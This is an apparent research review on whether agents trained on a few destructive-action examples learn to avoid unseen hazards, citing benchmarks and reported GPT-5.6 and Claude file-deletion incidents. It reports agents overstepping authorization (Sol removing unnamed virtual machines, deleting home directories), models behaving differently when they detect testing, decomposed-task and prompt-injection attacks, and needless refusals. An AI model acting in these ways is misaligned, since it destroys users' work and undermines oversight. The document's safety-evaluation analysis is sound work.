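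However, small edits often go wrong. In the image experiment, 72% of the edits failed an automatic check, and people found that 23% of the images that passed didn't match the instructions.

A faulty near-miss can be worse than none, because if the supposed backup is empty, rewarding the deletion trains the agent to destroy the only copy. Even at a 1% error rate, 1,000 generated near-misses would include ten such rewards, twice the number of original penalties.

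Developers therefore have to check what happened in each run as well as how they described it. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) splits a destructive task, such as deleting a computer's root folder, into several requests that look harmless on their own. It discards runs where the damage has already happened, because no next action could prevent it. It also checks that the agent can carry out each target action, and that the action is safe and stops the harmful task.

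### What a generator adds and leaves out

A thousand generated variants contain more information than the five deletions they came from, because the generator was trained on text about many other ways to lose data, and some of that knowledge goes into the variants. This is an advantage, but it means the agent is learning from more than the five examples.

The generator can also omit cases its user doesn't think to ask for. Mou and colleagues note that their environments cover only the subjects in the two datasets they started from, and that their system doesn't generate new attack strategies. Loye and colleagues say their model may fail on attacks outside their list of risks. A developer who asks for "accidental deletions" could get ten thousand examples, none of which shows the agent switching off the backups a week before the disk fails.

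Generated examples can also share a style. Suppose the generator always calls the precious folder `family_photos` and leaves a note saying it is the only copy. The agent could then learn to look for the note. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of generated agent runs, warns that adding diversity without checking the structure can produce data that follows a template. Ren and Sutherland found that small models treated all of ChatGPT's responses as similar, which suggests that such a style could be a strong cue.

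Near-misses from the same generator help here, because the agent can't use the generator's style to tell safe examples from dangerous ones when both share it. The agent may still learn to be careful only in scenes that look generated, and a developer needs tests from another source to detect this. The driving experiment included such a test. The system's failure rate fell by 2.8 percentage points on scenarios from its own generator and by 1.9 points on scenarios from a different one, but both figures are too uncertain to show that the gains differ.

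### What would show that variety can replace number

Suppose a developer trains three copies of an agent on 1,000 examples each, for the same number of steps. The first trains on the five deletions, each repeated 200 times. The second trains on the five deletions plus 995 generated variants and near-misses. The third trains on 1,000 separately staged cases from many hazard families, including both disasters and safe counterparts.

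Variants would have stood in for more examples if the copy trained on them had avoided unseen hazards as often as the copy trained on staged cases, and had completed as much safe work. If the copy trained on variants had only done better than the copy trained on repetitions, the variants would have helped but not fully made up for the missing cases.

*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) points out that data augmentation can succeed by recreating the test examples, in which case the model doesn't need to generalize. This could spoil the experiment, because a generator asked for varied ways to lose data will probably write a force-push eventually. The developer would have to remove it from the training data before using force-pushes as a test. Outside the experiment, the developer should leave it in, because an agent that has practised on force-pushes doesn't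 have to infer their danger from examples of deleted photographs.

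## How tests on unseen kinds of hazard measure avoidance

Any test of unseen hazards has to leave something out of training, and the score depends on what is left out. The four views differ partly because their evidence comes from tests that left out different things, such as wordings, subjects, tools or kinds of harm.

### Why a random split overstates generalization

Suppose a developer has recorded 1,000 disasters, 100 from each of ten hazard families, and picks 200 at random for testing. Every family will almost certainly appear in both training and test, so an agent could pass by learning a list of forbidden commands for each family. Those lists would be useless against an eleventh family. The developer could instead keep all 100 force-pushes out of training and test the agent on them. Force-pushes would then be a held-out hazard family, and lists learned from the other nine families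 wouldn't help the agent pass.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, measured how much the split matters. They used 1,220 recorded agent steps from four domains, 352 of them labelled unsafe. Their classifier was only a lookup table that stored, for each tool, whether most of its training steps were unsafe. For an unknown tool, it gave the most common label overall. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe steps caught with the share of flagged steps that were unsafe.

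The table scored 0.901 when training and test steps came from all four domains, even though no run had steps in both sets. It scored 0.495 when tested on a domain left out of training. Only 17.3% of the steps used a tool that also appeared in another domain, so most of its predictions were guesses. A high score on mixed domains therefore doesn't show that a system recognises danger.

Many published tests fall between these two splits. *HazardAuditor* (2026) keeps each test case out of training, which prevents leaks but still lets its monitor train on similar cases. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated household robot to avoid hazards such as leaving a stove on. When its tasks involved new objects but familiar kinds of hazard, the robot completed 46.9% of them safely, up from 4.8% before training.

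### Four ways to draw a family

There is no single correct way to divide hazards into families. A developer who trains an agent on the five `rm -rf` deletions could call a test action new because of its command, its tool, the kind of harm it does or the way the harm comes about:

| Test action | Command | Tool | Kind of harm | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting files with `find -delete` | New | Seen | Seen | Seen |
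| Deleting files through a cloud-storage tool | New | New | Seen | Seen |
| Force-pushing over a colleague's branch | New | Seen | Seen | New |
| Publishing a user's private files from the command line | New | Seen | New | New |

An agent that has only learned to avoid deleting files would pass the first two tests and fail the others. Splitting by tool works particularly badly for coding agents because they do so much through the command line. Under that split, the force-push counts as familiar and an ordinary deletion in cloud storage counts as new.

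Families of hazards can also be broad or narrow. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) sorts household dangers into five categories and 41 causes. Each cause combines an action, an object and a property, such as wiping a stove burner that is hot. Holding out only that cause leaves other fire hazards in training, so it is a much easier test than holding out the whole fire category.

A test case can involve an unseen kind of harm but a familiar attack strategy. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) labels 2,653 cases by ten kinds of harm and ten attack strategies. If a developer holds out all destructive actions, the agent can still train on every strategy used to disguise them. To test the agent on a new harm and a new strategy together, the developer has to remove both from training entirely. If the cases were spread evenly, only about 27 would combine the two. *ATBench*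 uses 8 sources of risk, 14 ways of failing and 10 harms, which allow 1,120 combinations, more than twice its 497 unsafe runs.

The difficulty of the test also depends on which hazard family is held out. In *AgentHazard*, attacks on one model in the Claude Code harness succeeded 61% of the time when they aimed to steal hidden prompts and 84% of the time when they aimed to exhaust a computer's resources. Developers should therefore rotate the held-out family, because an easy one could make the training look more effective than it is.

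Cases that belong to several families need extra care. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes handling them in a test on chat models by using a judge model to give each request every label that applied, dropping any request that also belonged to the test category, and checking the rest by hand. A deletion that also overwrites a colleague's work would need the same treatment.

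### Training on file-system tasks and testing on other tools

*Reassembling Distributed Risk*, which deals with malicious users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, directly tested whether a defence transfers between tools. It trained the defence on 55 file-system tasks, then tested it on 295 tasks in eight other domains, including a terminal, a database, GitLab and a shopping site.

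The defence leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Before each action, an added encoder reads the whole history and condenses it into eight vectors, which the model receives along with its normal input. The table shows results on the eight held-out domains. A "safe stop" means the agent ended the task before doing the harm.

| Model | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with it | Safe stops without the defence | Safe stops with it |
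|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 6.1% | 39.7% | 92.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 0.0% | 38.3% | 98.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 31.2% | 85.8% |

The defence cut attack success from 41.0–63.4% to 0.0–6.8%, with no single domain above 13.3%. It caused no refusals in 50 harmless tasks. The drop in attack success is strong evidence that agents learn more than command names, since an agent can't apply a list of file commands to a shopping site.

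However, the researchers held out tools but used the same eight types of attack throughout the benchmark, so an agent could train on deleting files and then be tested on a similar deletion in a database. When they tested prompt injection with AgentDojo, the defence helped much less. Attack success fell from 20.7% to 13.1% for Qwen, from 17.1% to 11.8% for Ministral and from 4.1% to 3.5% for Gemma. This is closer to a test on a new kind of hazard, although the difference is in how the attack reaches the agent.

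The training also relied on caution the models already had. The researchers created the training targets by stating each harmful task plainly to the same model and recording how it stopped, so the training taught the agent to recognise disguised versions of tasks it would already refuse. Targets from other models worked less well. In a smaller test on 30 harmful tasks, attacks on Qwen succeeded 36.7% of the time after training on targets from Kimi-K2.5, and never after training on Qwen's own. The study therefore shows that training on a few dozen tasks can extend existing caution across tools, but not that it can teach caution about an unfamiliar danger.

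### Dangerous twins for robots

A low rate of disasters is hard to interpret unless we know that the agent could have caused one. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with pairs of robot tasks that need nearly the same movements. In one pair, the first task is to insert an object into a harmless slot, and the second is to insert it into a power socket.

Researchers trained four robot models on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks and none of dangerous tasks. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of a matching set of dangerous ones. By the end of training, the strongest model, π0, succeeded at 36% of safe tasks and 33% of dangerous ones in simulation. On a real robot arm, with harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for a baby, the figures were 46.0% and 39.6%.

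Early in training, the same models rarely completed a dangerous task, but only because they could hardly complete any task. As they learned the safe tasks, they also got better at completing the dangerous versions, without learning to avoid them. This isn't surprising, since no demonstration showed a robot declining to act, but it means that training on safe demonstrations alone can make an agent more dangerous. A coding agent trained only on successful file clean-ups might likewise get better at deleting the wrong files.

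Chen and colleagues then added one demonstration of refusal for every safe demonstration. In simulation, π0's success at dangerous tasks fell from 33% to 4%, while its success at safe tasks stayed at 36%. On the real arm, success at dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in pairs of tasks that look alike, such as handing a baby a safe or a dangerous object, which suggests that the models relied partly on appearance. The demonstrated refusals were for dangerous instructions like those in the test, so this result doesn't show transfer to a held-out family.

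The researchers also recorded how far each robot got, because a robot that drops a fork just before reaching the socket hasn't refused the task. In the socket task, the model NORA would look slightly safer than VLA-Adapter if only completed dangerous actions were counted (34% compared with 36%), but it reached the point of imminent harm much more often (62% compared with 46%).

### What zero failures can prove

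Suppose an agent has no failures in n independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that we can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
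| 100 | 3.0% |
| 295 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With the defence in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, Ministral had no failures in 295 tasks across eight domains. If the tasks were a random sample from those domains, its failure rate on similar tasks would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But there are only eight trials for estimating how it would do in new domains. Even if it passed every task in all eight, it could still fail in up to 31% of other domains, at the same confidence level. Testing twenty domains without a failure would lower that limit to 14%, but adding tasks to the same eight would not lower it.

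*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives the same bound, 13.91%, for a test with no false alarms across 20 components, and warns that it doesn't cover unseen classes of component. The bound assumes that the families tested are a random sample of all families. Developers test the families they think of, so the true share of failures could be higher than the bound.

An agent can also pass a family of tasks by luck. If it destroys data in 10% of the family's tasks, it has a 21% chance of completing 15 tasks without a failure. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes this problem with robot skills that had to complete 100 test episodes without an abort. A skill that aborts 1% of the time passes that test 37% of the time, and one skill that passed later aborted in use.

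A thousand attempts at one staged deletion give a precise failure rate for that deletion but very little information about others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI companies' published results and found that one of OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Such runs can't simply be counted as independent trials.

Ordinary testing may provide almost no evidence about very rare disasters. An agent that causes one disaster in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without one, so a clean result barely distinguishes it from a perfectly safe agent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) generalizes this with a theorem that, for any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which observing no harm can't be informative evidence of safety.

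### Other reasons an agent might pass

An agent that can't do the task may look careful. On 102 hard cases for phone-operating agents, *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) found that Gemini, Claude and Seed models failed to do anything useful 37–44% of the time. When they did act, they acted safely 82–89% of the time. Suppose an agent does nothing useful in 40% of cases and acts safely in 85% of the rest. It scores 91% if inaction counts as safe, but it acts safely in only 51% of all cases. In *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, 12.5% of outcomes were harmless only because the agent had abandoned the task or refused unnecessarily.

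An agent may also cause no harm because it never met the hazard. If it crashes before it reaches the folder of photographs, the test hasn't measured its restraint. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording separately whether an agent met a hazard and how it responded. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviewed 102 evaluations and found that they rarely report whether the agent met the hazard, and that only 43 record safe stopping in any form.

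It is harder to rule out that an agent learned about a hazard in earlier training. Pretraining data includes accounts of dropped database tables and lost code branches, so a developer who holds a hazard out of the safety training cannot also keep it out of pretraining. The agents in *Reassembling Distributed Risk* already stopped safely in 31–40% of held-out tasks before safety training, so only the improvement over that rate is evidence of generalization.

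Tests that hold out a topic have the same limit. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that, in three of four cases, a classifier did about as well without training on a risk topic as with it. That is encouraging, but the classifier only had to label text as unsafe. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that different types of harm seem to share an internal mechanism in chat models, so a held-out topic may be partly familiar to the model.

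The wording of a test can also give away the answer. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 models could monitor agents and interrupt them before irreversible harm. In one example, the files about to be deleted carry the tag `CRITICAL_ASSET`. When the researchers replaced alarming vocabulary with neutral words, the open models largely lost their ability to anticipate danger, though the leading closed models kept it. A test of coding agents should therefore use neutral names, so that the agent has to find out for itself how important a file is.

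Finally, the model may notice that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in real use. Extra tests then only measure its test behaviour more precisely. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues mathematically that if every observation depends on one policy the model adopts under test, combining many sources of evidence can't reveal more than that policy does. Realistic machines and replayed work sessions make a test harder to spot, but an experimenter still has to check whether the model's reasoning mentions being tested, and a model could notice the test without mentioning it.

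### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct experiment would vary the number of severe examples and the form they take, then test the agent on families kept out of training. It could use 1, 5, 20 and 100 examples in each of three forms:

- **Penalties:** the agent starts just before a mistake it has made itself and receives a negative reward if it repeats it.
- **Demonstrations:** the agent imitates the right action from the same starting point.
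- **Demonstrations with reasons:** the agent imitates the same action preceded by an explanation of what could be lost.

This gives 12 versions of the agent, plus one trained with no severe examples. Each distinct situation counts as one example, however often training repeats it. All versions should have the same ordinary training data and the same number of training steps. Adding reasons to the examples also makes them longer, so another control should pair the demonstrations with irrelevant text as long as the reasons.

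It matters that every form starts at the same decision, because comparing whole runs can obscure what the agent is meant to learn. In Lee and colleagues' test with new objects, the rate of safe success was 7.5% after preference training on whole safe and unsafe runs, 43.4% after imitation, and 46.9% after training on pairs that differed at a single dangerous step.

All the training examples could come from one family of hazards, such as deleting files, while the test covers at least 20 others. Each test family needs perhaps 20 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe version that differs only in the fact that makes the action dangerous. For example, two database tasks might differ only in whether a working backup exists. Researchers should repeat the experiment with other training families and other examples, since a result from a single example could depend heavily on which example they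 chose.

Someone who hasn't seen the training examples should write the test. *EnvTrap* (2026) is an example of this approach in robotics. GPT-5 proposed new hazards without seeing the researchers' own list of hazards or their training data, and the researchers fixed the final set before testing. One hazard was an object that falls when the robot opens a drawer, and the matching harmless scene had the object elsewhere. *EnvTrap* tested a separate guard, whereas this experiment would test the agent's own policy.

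*V3AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, distinguishes completed work, safe stops, and attempts that end harmlessly but unfinished. With a category for harmful outcomes added, these results would show whether an agent had found a safe way to do the job. The main score could be the share of task pairs in which the agent avoids the disaster in the dangerous version and completes the safe version. Agents that always refuse or always go ahead would score zero.

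The experiment should compare two versions of the same model, one from before its developer's safety training and one from after. If five examples lead only the second version to avoid unseen hazards, they are probably bringing out caution that the model had already learned.

If a few examples are enough, one to five should sharply reduce disasters in the held-out hazard families. If agents learn only the examples' surface features, even 100 examples should help mainly with deletions. If penalties make agents too cautious, they should cause fewer disasters but also complete fewer of the safe twins. If the reasons given with examples matter most, five demonstrations with explanations could work better than 100 without them.

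Twenty families of hazard wouldn't be enough to certify an agent as safe. An agent would have to get through 59 families without a failure just to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails in fewer than 5% of them. Comparing two training methods takes far fewer families. If reasons made no difference, training with reasons would have only a 1 in 256 chance of doing better in all of eight families.

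No published study appears to have tested whether agents learn to avoid unseen kinds of hazard from a handful of examples. Pham and colleagues varied the number of safety examples, but only for chat models and familiar categories of harm. Kovalenko and Redchych compared penalties with demonstrations, using thousands of examples, and Li and colleagues tested explanations with at least 1,250 examples. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* tests models on held-out tools but uses only one training-set size. *HazardArena* includes matched twins but doesn't hold out a family of hazards. OpenAI's test of destructive actions scores finished models, so it doesn't measure how many examples their training needed.

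## What the record of deployed coding agents shows

OpenAI has described one kind of data loss that it trained its coding agents to avoid, but it doesn't disclose how many examples of data loss they train on. Users have since reported several other kinds. These reports are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they involve real agents and files.

### Training agents to leave a user's edits alone

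The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. An agent fixing a bug might find that a file has changed since it last read it. If it mistakes the change for an error and restores the old version, the user loses work that may exist nowhere else.

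To counter this, OpenAI trained the model with the simulated user described earlier and rewarded the model for leaving conflicting edits alone. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.2-Codex a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, plus an instruction in the agent's prompt to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

The risk that OpenAI describes in these documents includes any simple request that hides a destructive command, such as "clean the folder". The training is much narrower, since the simulated user covers only one hazard family, overwriting another person's work, and mainly one situation within it. OpenAI's test of destructive actions has a similar scope. It measures whether an agent can finish a task without overwriting changes that the testers planted, so a good score is little evidence of how the agent handles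 other hazard families.

OpenAI published these scores for the three GPT-5.6 models (Sol is the largest and Luna the smallest) and their predecessor. The last column is the second score divided by the first, which assumes that each run either passes or fails:

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly | Share of careful runs that were also correct |
|---|---|---|---|
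| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 | 44% |

The combined score is useful because it doesn't reward agents that protect the user's edits by getting nothing done, but it obscures a difference between Sol and GPT-5.5. Sol overwrote something in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%. They tie only because Sol correctly finished a slightly larger share of the runs in which it overwrote nothing.

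The difference could be noise. OpenAI does not report the number of test cases, and a five-point gap would need roughly 400 cases per model to reach two standard errors. GPT-5.5 may also have been tested with extra prompting that GPT-5.6 did not have, which would make the comparison uneven. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with prompts that urged caution, but it trained GPT-5.6 to do without them so that the models could work more independently.

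Even so, these results are for the hazard that OpenAI trained on. The tasks are deliberately hard, but if agents fail 12–27% of the time on a familiar kind of mistake, they may also fail often on unfamiliar ones.

### The warning before release

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 scores on 9 July 2026, along with a forecast of how Sol would behave in the company's own coding work. To make the forecast, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue recorded sessions from the same point with simulated tools, and a monitor graded the severity of their actions from 0 to 4. Sol took more actions of severity 3, the level at which a reasonable user would strongly object, than GPT-5.5 did. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. No action reached level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

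The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed Sol a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, Sol picked the simulated one 42% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%.

OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. Its later simulation for GPT-6 Astra produced one flag in about 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a developer who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would encounter one about every 80 working days. Most of these wouldn't be deletions, and OpenAI's staff don't use agents the way other people do. But a rate that looks negligible per task can still anger users regularly.

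OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence at its highest reasoning settings accounts for part of the increase, and has seen stronger effects when system prompts emphasize persistence. This resembles what happened with the clinical agent, which asked fewer questions once training rewarded efficiency, although OpenAI hasn't tested whether the effect of training on user edits weakened in the same way.

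In one of OpenAI's examples, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed uncommitted work on one of the machines.

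### The July deletions

Reports of lost files began to spread within a week of the system card's release. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes three. Matt Shumer, a tech investor, lost what he called "almost ALL" of the files on his Mac, and his screenshot showed the agent running `rm -rf`. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost the contents of a live production database. A third user, Joey Kudish, recovered his data from backups.

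*The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) states that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. In this mode, the agent's commands run directly on the user's computer. The default sandbox on Mac and Linux confines the agent's edits to the current project, so it would normally prevent the agent from deleting a home directory.

OpenAI investigated what Sottiaux, the head of its Codex team, called "a handful of reports". In the statement that Willison quotes, the agent usually deleted the home directory after trying to redefine `HOME`, the variable that holds its location, so that it pointed to a temporary directory. Sottiaux doesn't spell out the intermediate steps, but one way this could happen is:

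1. The agent creates a temporary directory and sets `HOME` to its location, so that a program it is testing will write its settings there.
2. The test finishes, and the agent decides to clean up.
3. The agent runs `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which means "delete whatever directory `HOME` now refers to".
4. The new setting applied only to the earlier command, so `HOME` refers to the user's real directory again.

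The command's text is the same whether the variable points to an empty temporary directory or ten years of somebody's work, so the agent would have to print the variable's value to know what the command would delete.

Sottiaux offered this explanation only as the most common one, and it doesn't cover every case. In the screenshot from Lemos, the agent wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check whether the parts of a program work together. They often empty the database first so that each run starts from the same state, which is harmless in a test database.

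The problem predates GPT-5.6. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user described asking GPT-5.4 to remove unnecessary files from one project. The agent started deleting the whole C: drive, and the user lost about 700 GB.

### Several fixes at once

OpenAI's first response was mostly about the software around the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux's plan to update the agent's standing instructions, steer more users towards safer permission modes and add safeguards to the harness. He said such deletions happened "extremely rarely" but gave no rate.

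By August, Codex was checking the target of a deletion command before running it, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Decoder. OpenAI had also removed one way users could enter full-access mode by accident.

Only one of these accounts, an unsigned Daily News summary titled *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, mentions further training. It lists reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour among the fixes, along with an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `HOME` and stricter automatic checks on risky deletions.

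If that is right, this is the nearest real case to a developer training an agent on five deletions, because OpenAI started from a handful of accidents with a shared cause and wanted to prevent more. But the summary doesn't give the number of training cases, and OpenAI could easily have staged thousands of variants. The other fixes would also make the effect of the training hard to isolate. If the agent stops deleting home directories, it could be because it no longer writes the command, because its instructions forbid it, or because the harness blocks it.

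After such training, only accidents of other kinds can show how far its lessons spread.

*Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Windows user who asked Codex on 4 August to audit files from earlier sessions and lost an entire home directory. One session file contained a copy of Codex's own safety instructions, which included the destructive command. Bash, the program that runs typed commands, executed part of that file as if it were code. The agent may never have chosen to delete anything, so a penalty on deletion commands might not have prevented the loss.

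In a later report, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the GitHub user lasertiger claims that GPT-6 Sol wrecked the software that starts and manages a Linux server's services, at a cost of more than $10,000. If this one user's account is accurate, a newer model caused a different kind of severe damage when asked to do a routine restart.

### Mistakes that a careful agent could also make

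The obvious reading of this history is that OpenAI's agents learned something about edits but nothing about avoiding data loss in general. OpenAI trained them with a simulated user to preserve edits that appear in the middle of a task, and they then destroyed home directories and databases.

The trouble is that a much better lesson might not have prevented the July deletions either. At least three rules are consistent with the reward for keeping a user's edits. The table shows what an agent following each would do, assuming that it took the home directory for a temporary one and the live database for a test database:

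| What the agent learned | A user's edit appears mid-task | Home directory | Live database | Virtual machines the user didn't name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep edits that appear mid-task | Holds back | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Avoid irreversible loss of other people's data | Holds back | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Holds back |
| Find out exactly what an action will destroy before taking it | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |

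Even an agent that cares most about protecting other people's data will delete a home directory if it believes the directory is temporary. Because such an agent doesn't recognise the danger, we can't tell from the home-directory cases whether an agent learned the narrow rule or the broader rule about loss. The rule from the five-deletions example, never to use `rm -rf`, is crude but would have prevented Shumer's loss, because it applies even when the agent is wrong about what it is deleting.

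The virtual machine case is better evidence of narrow learning. The user gave Sol three names, and Sol chose machines with different names. It already had the information it needed to see that its permission didn't cover them. An agent that had learned to protect other people's work in general should have stopped to ask. However, this is a single case that OpenAI selected as an illustration, and Sol may have assumed that the user had mistyped the names, which would make this partly a failure of recognition too.

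In its destructive-actions test, OpenAI had a second model read only the agent's reasoning and judge whether the agent had mishandled the user's changes. This worked much better for Sol than for GPT-5.5, because Sol more often described the deletions and reversions it was planning. OpenAI thinks this means the behaviour is easier to see, not more frequent. Sol's descriptions suggest that it often knows it is removing something that was already there when it overwrites a user's edits. It may not know that the user will mind, but this awareness would still make these cases closer to a failure of restraint than the home-directory deletions are.

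Sol also did well at asking for permission when the system message gave it an explicit policy, so that it didn't have to infer one from examples. In OpenAI's tests of agents that operate a computer, it scored 0.98 for confirming financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes messages and 0.93 for other actions that need confirmation. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, but they fit the idea that the agent can hold back from actions it recognises as risky. A written policy on deletions wouldn't help, though, with a directory that the agent takes for its own.

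### Similar accidents with Claude

Anthropic trains its models separately, but they have caused comparable losses. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes one loss to a "variable collision", which usually means that two pieces of code use the same name for different things. A command meant for one location can then act on another.

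TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a deletion allegedly carried out by Claude Code. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* appears to describe the same accident. A junction is an entry in one folder that leads to another folder elsewhere on the computer. A program that deletes a folder and its contents may follow the junction and empty the second folder too. The agent could therefore have named exactly the folder it meant to delete and still destroyed files outside it.

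The command processed about 470 files a second, so nobody watching the screen could have done much once it was running. A supervisor who saw the command beforehand could have refused it, but would have needed to know about the junction.

These accidents weaken the case that OpenAI's training specifically is to blame. If agents from two companies make similar mistakes with paths, the cause is more likely to be something the agents share, such as working through a command line, which doesn't show everything that determines what a command will do. Checking the path before deleting anything would help if the agent also checks for junctions.

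The home-directory accident also shows that it can be hard to trace a loss to a particular policy. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's safety system had automatically switched the session to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, before the deletion. One model may have written part of the code and another the command that did the damage.

### Accidents without a denominator

Accident reports are a biased sample of what agents do. An agent that wipes a computer gets into the news, but the public would seldom hear about one that reverts an afternoon's edits. Reverting edits is the hazard that OpenAI trained on, so its absence from the headlines doesn't show that the training worked.

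Successful generalization is recorded even less often. If an agent declines to drop a database table because training on user edits made it more careful, nobody files a report. The known accidents include only the cases in which an agent wasn't careful enough.

The number of disasters can rise even as agents get safer. Suppose, with made-up figures, that agents cause 10 disasters per million sessions, and that new training generalizes well enough to prevent nine in ten of every kind. If use grows from 1 million sessions to 50 million in the meantime, disasters still rise from 10 to 50. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to publish how many sessions ran in each permission mode and how many of them ended in a loss.

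Accidents are concentrated in full-access mode for a similar reason. A sandboxed agent may issue the same mistaken command and get an error message. Vaughan's observation is good evidence that sandboxes prevent losses, but it doesn't show that the model behaves more carefully inside one. Researchers would need a record of the blocked commands to test that.

Comparing successive models doesn't solve the problem, because too much changes between them. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model became more persistent and OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautious prompting. Users may also give more access to an agent that seems more capable. Any of these changes could have contributed to the July deletions, even if the earlier safety training hadn't weakened or failed to generalize. Running both models with and without the cautious prompt, on the same tasks and with the same permissions, would at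 least separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

### Whether agents become safer and more useful together

If destructive actions become rarer from one version of an agent to the next, the rate of unnecessary refusals helps to show why. That rate should also fall if the agent has become better at telling safe actions from dangerous ones, but it should rise if the agent has only become more cautious in general.

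In OpenAI's scores, the larger of the three GPT-5.6 models avoid more overwrites and also complete more of their careful runs correctly, so greater ability seems to help with both. This agrees with what Asif and colleagues found across 13 models.

The move from GPT-5.5 to Sol looks more like a tradeoff. OpenAI wanted a more independent agent and dropped the cautious prompting. Sol then did slightly better at finishing careful runs and slightly worse at avoiding overwrites. The changes are small enough that they could be noise, but they are in the direction one would expect from asking an agent to be less careful.

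An agent can also stop refusing safe work but still waste time on it, so a falling refusal rate doesn't always mean less over-defence. In its studies of model reasoning, OpenAI has begun to test for a related fault, in which an agent asks for confirmation to avoid a task it could already carry out. OpenAI uses the test to find out whether a monitor can spot this behaviour, so the results don't show whether the behaviour is becoming more or less common.
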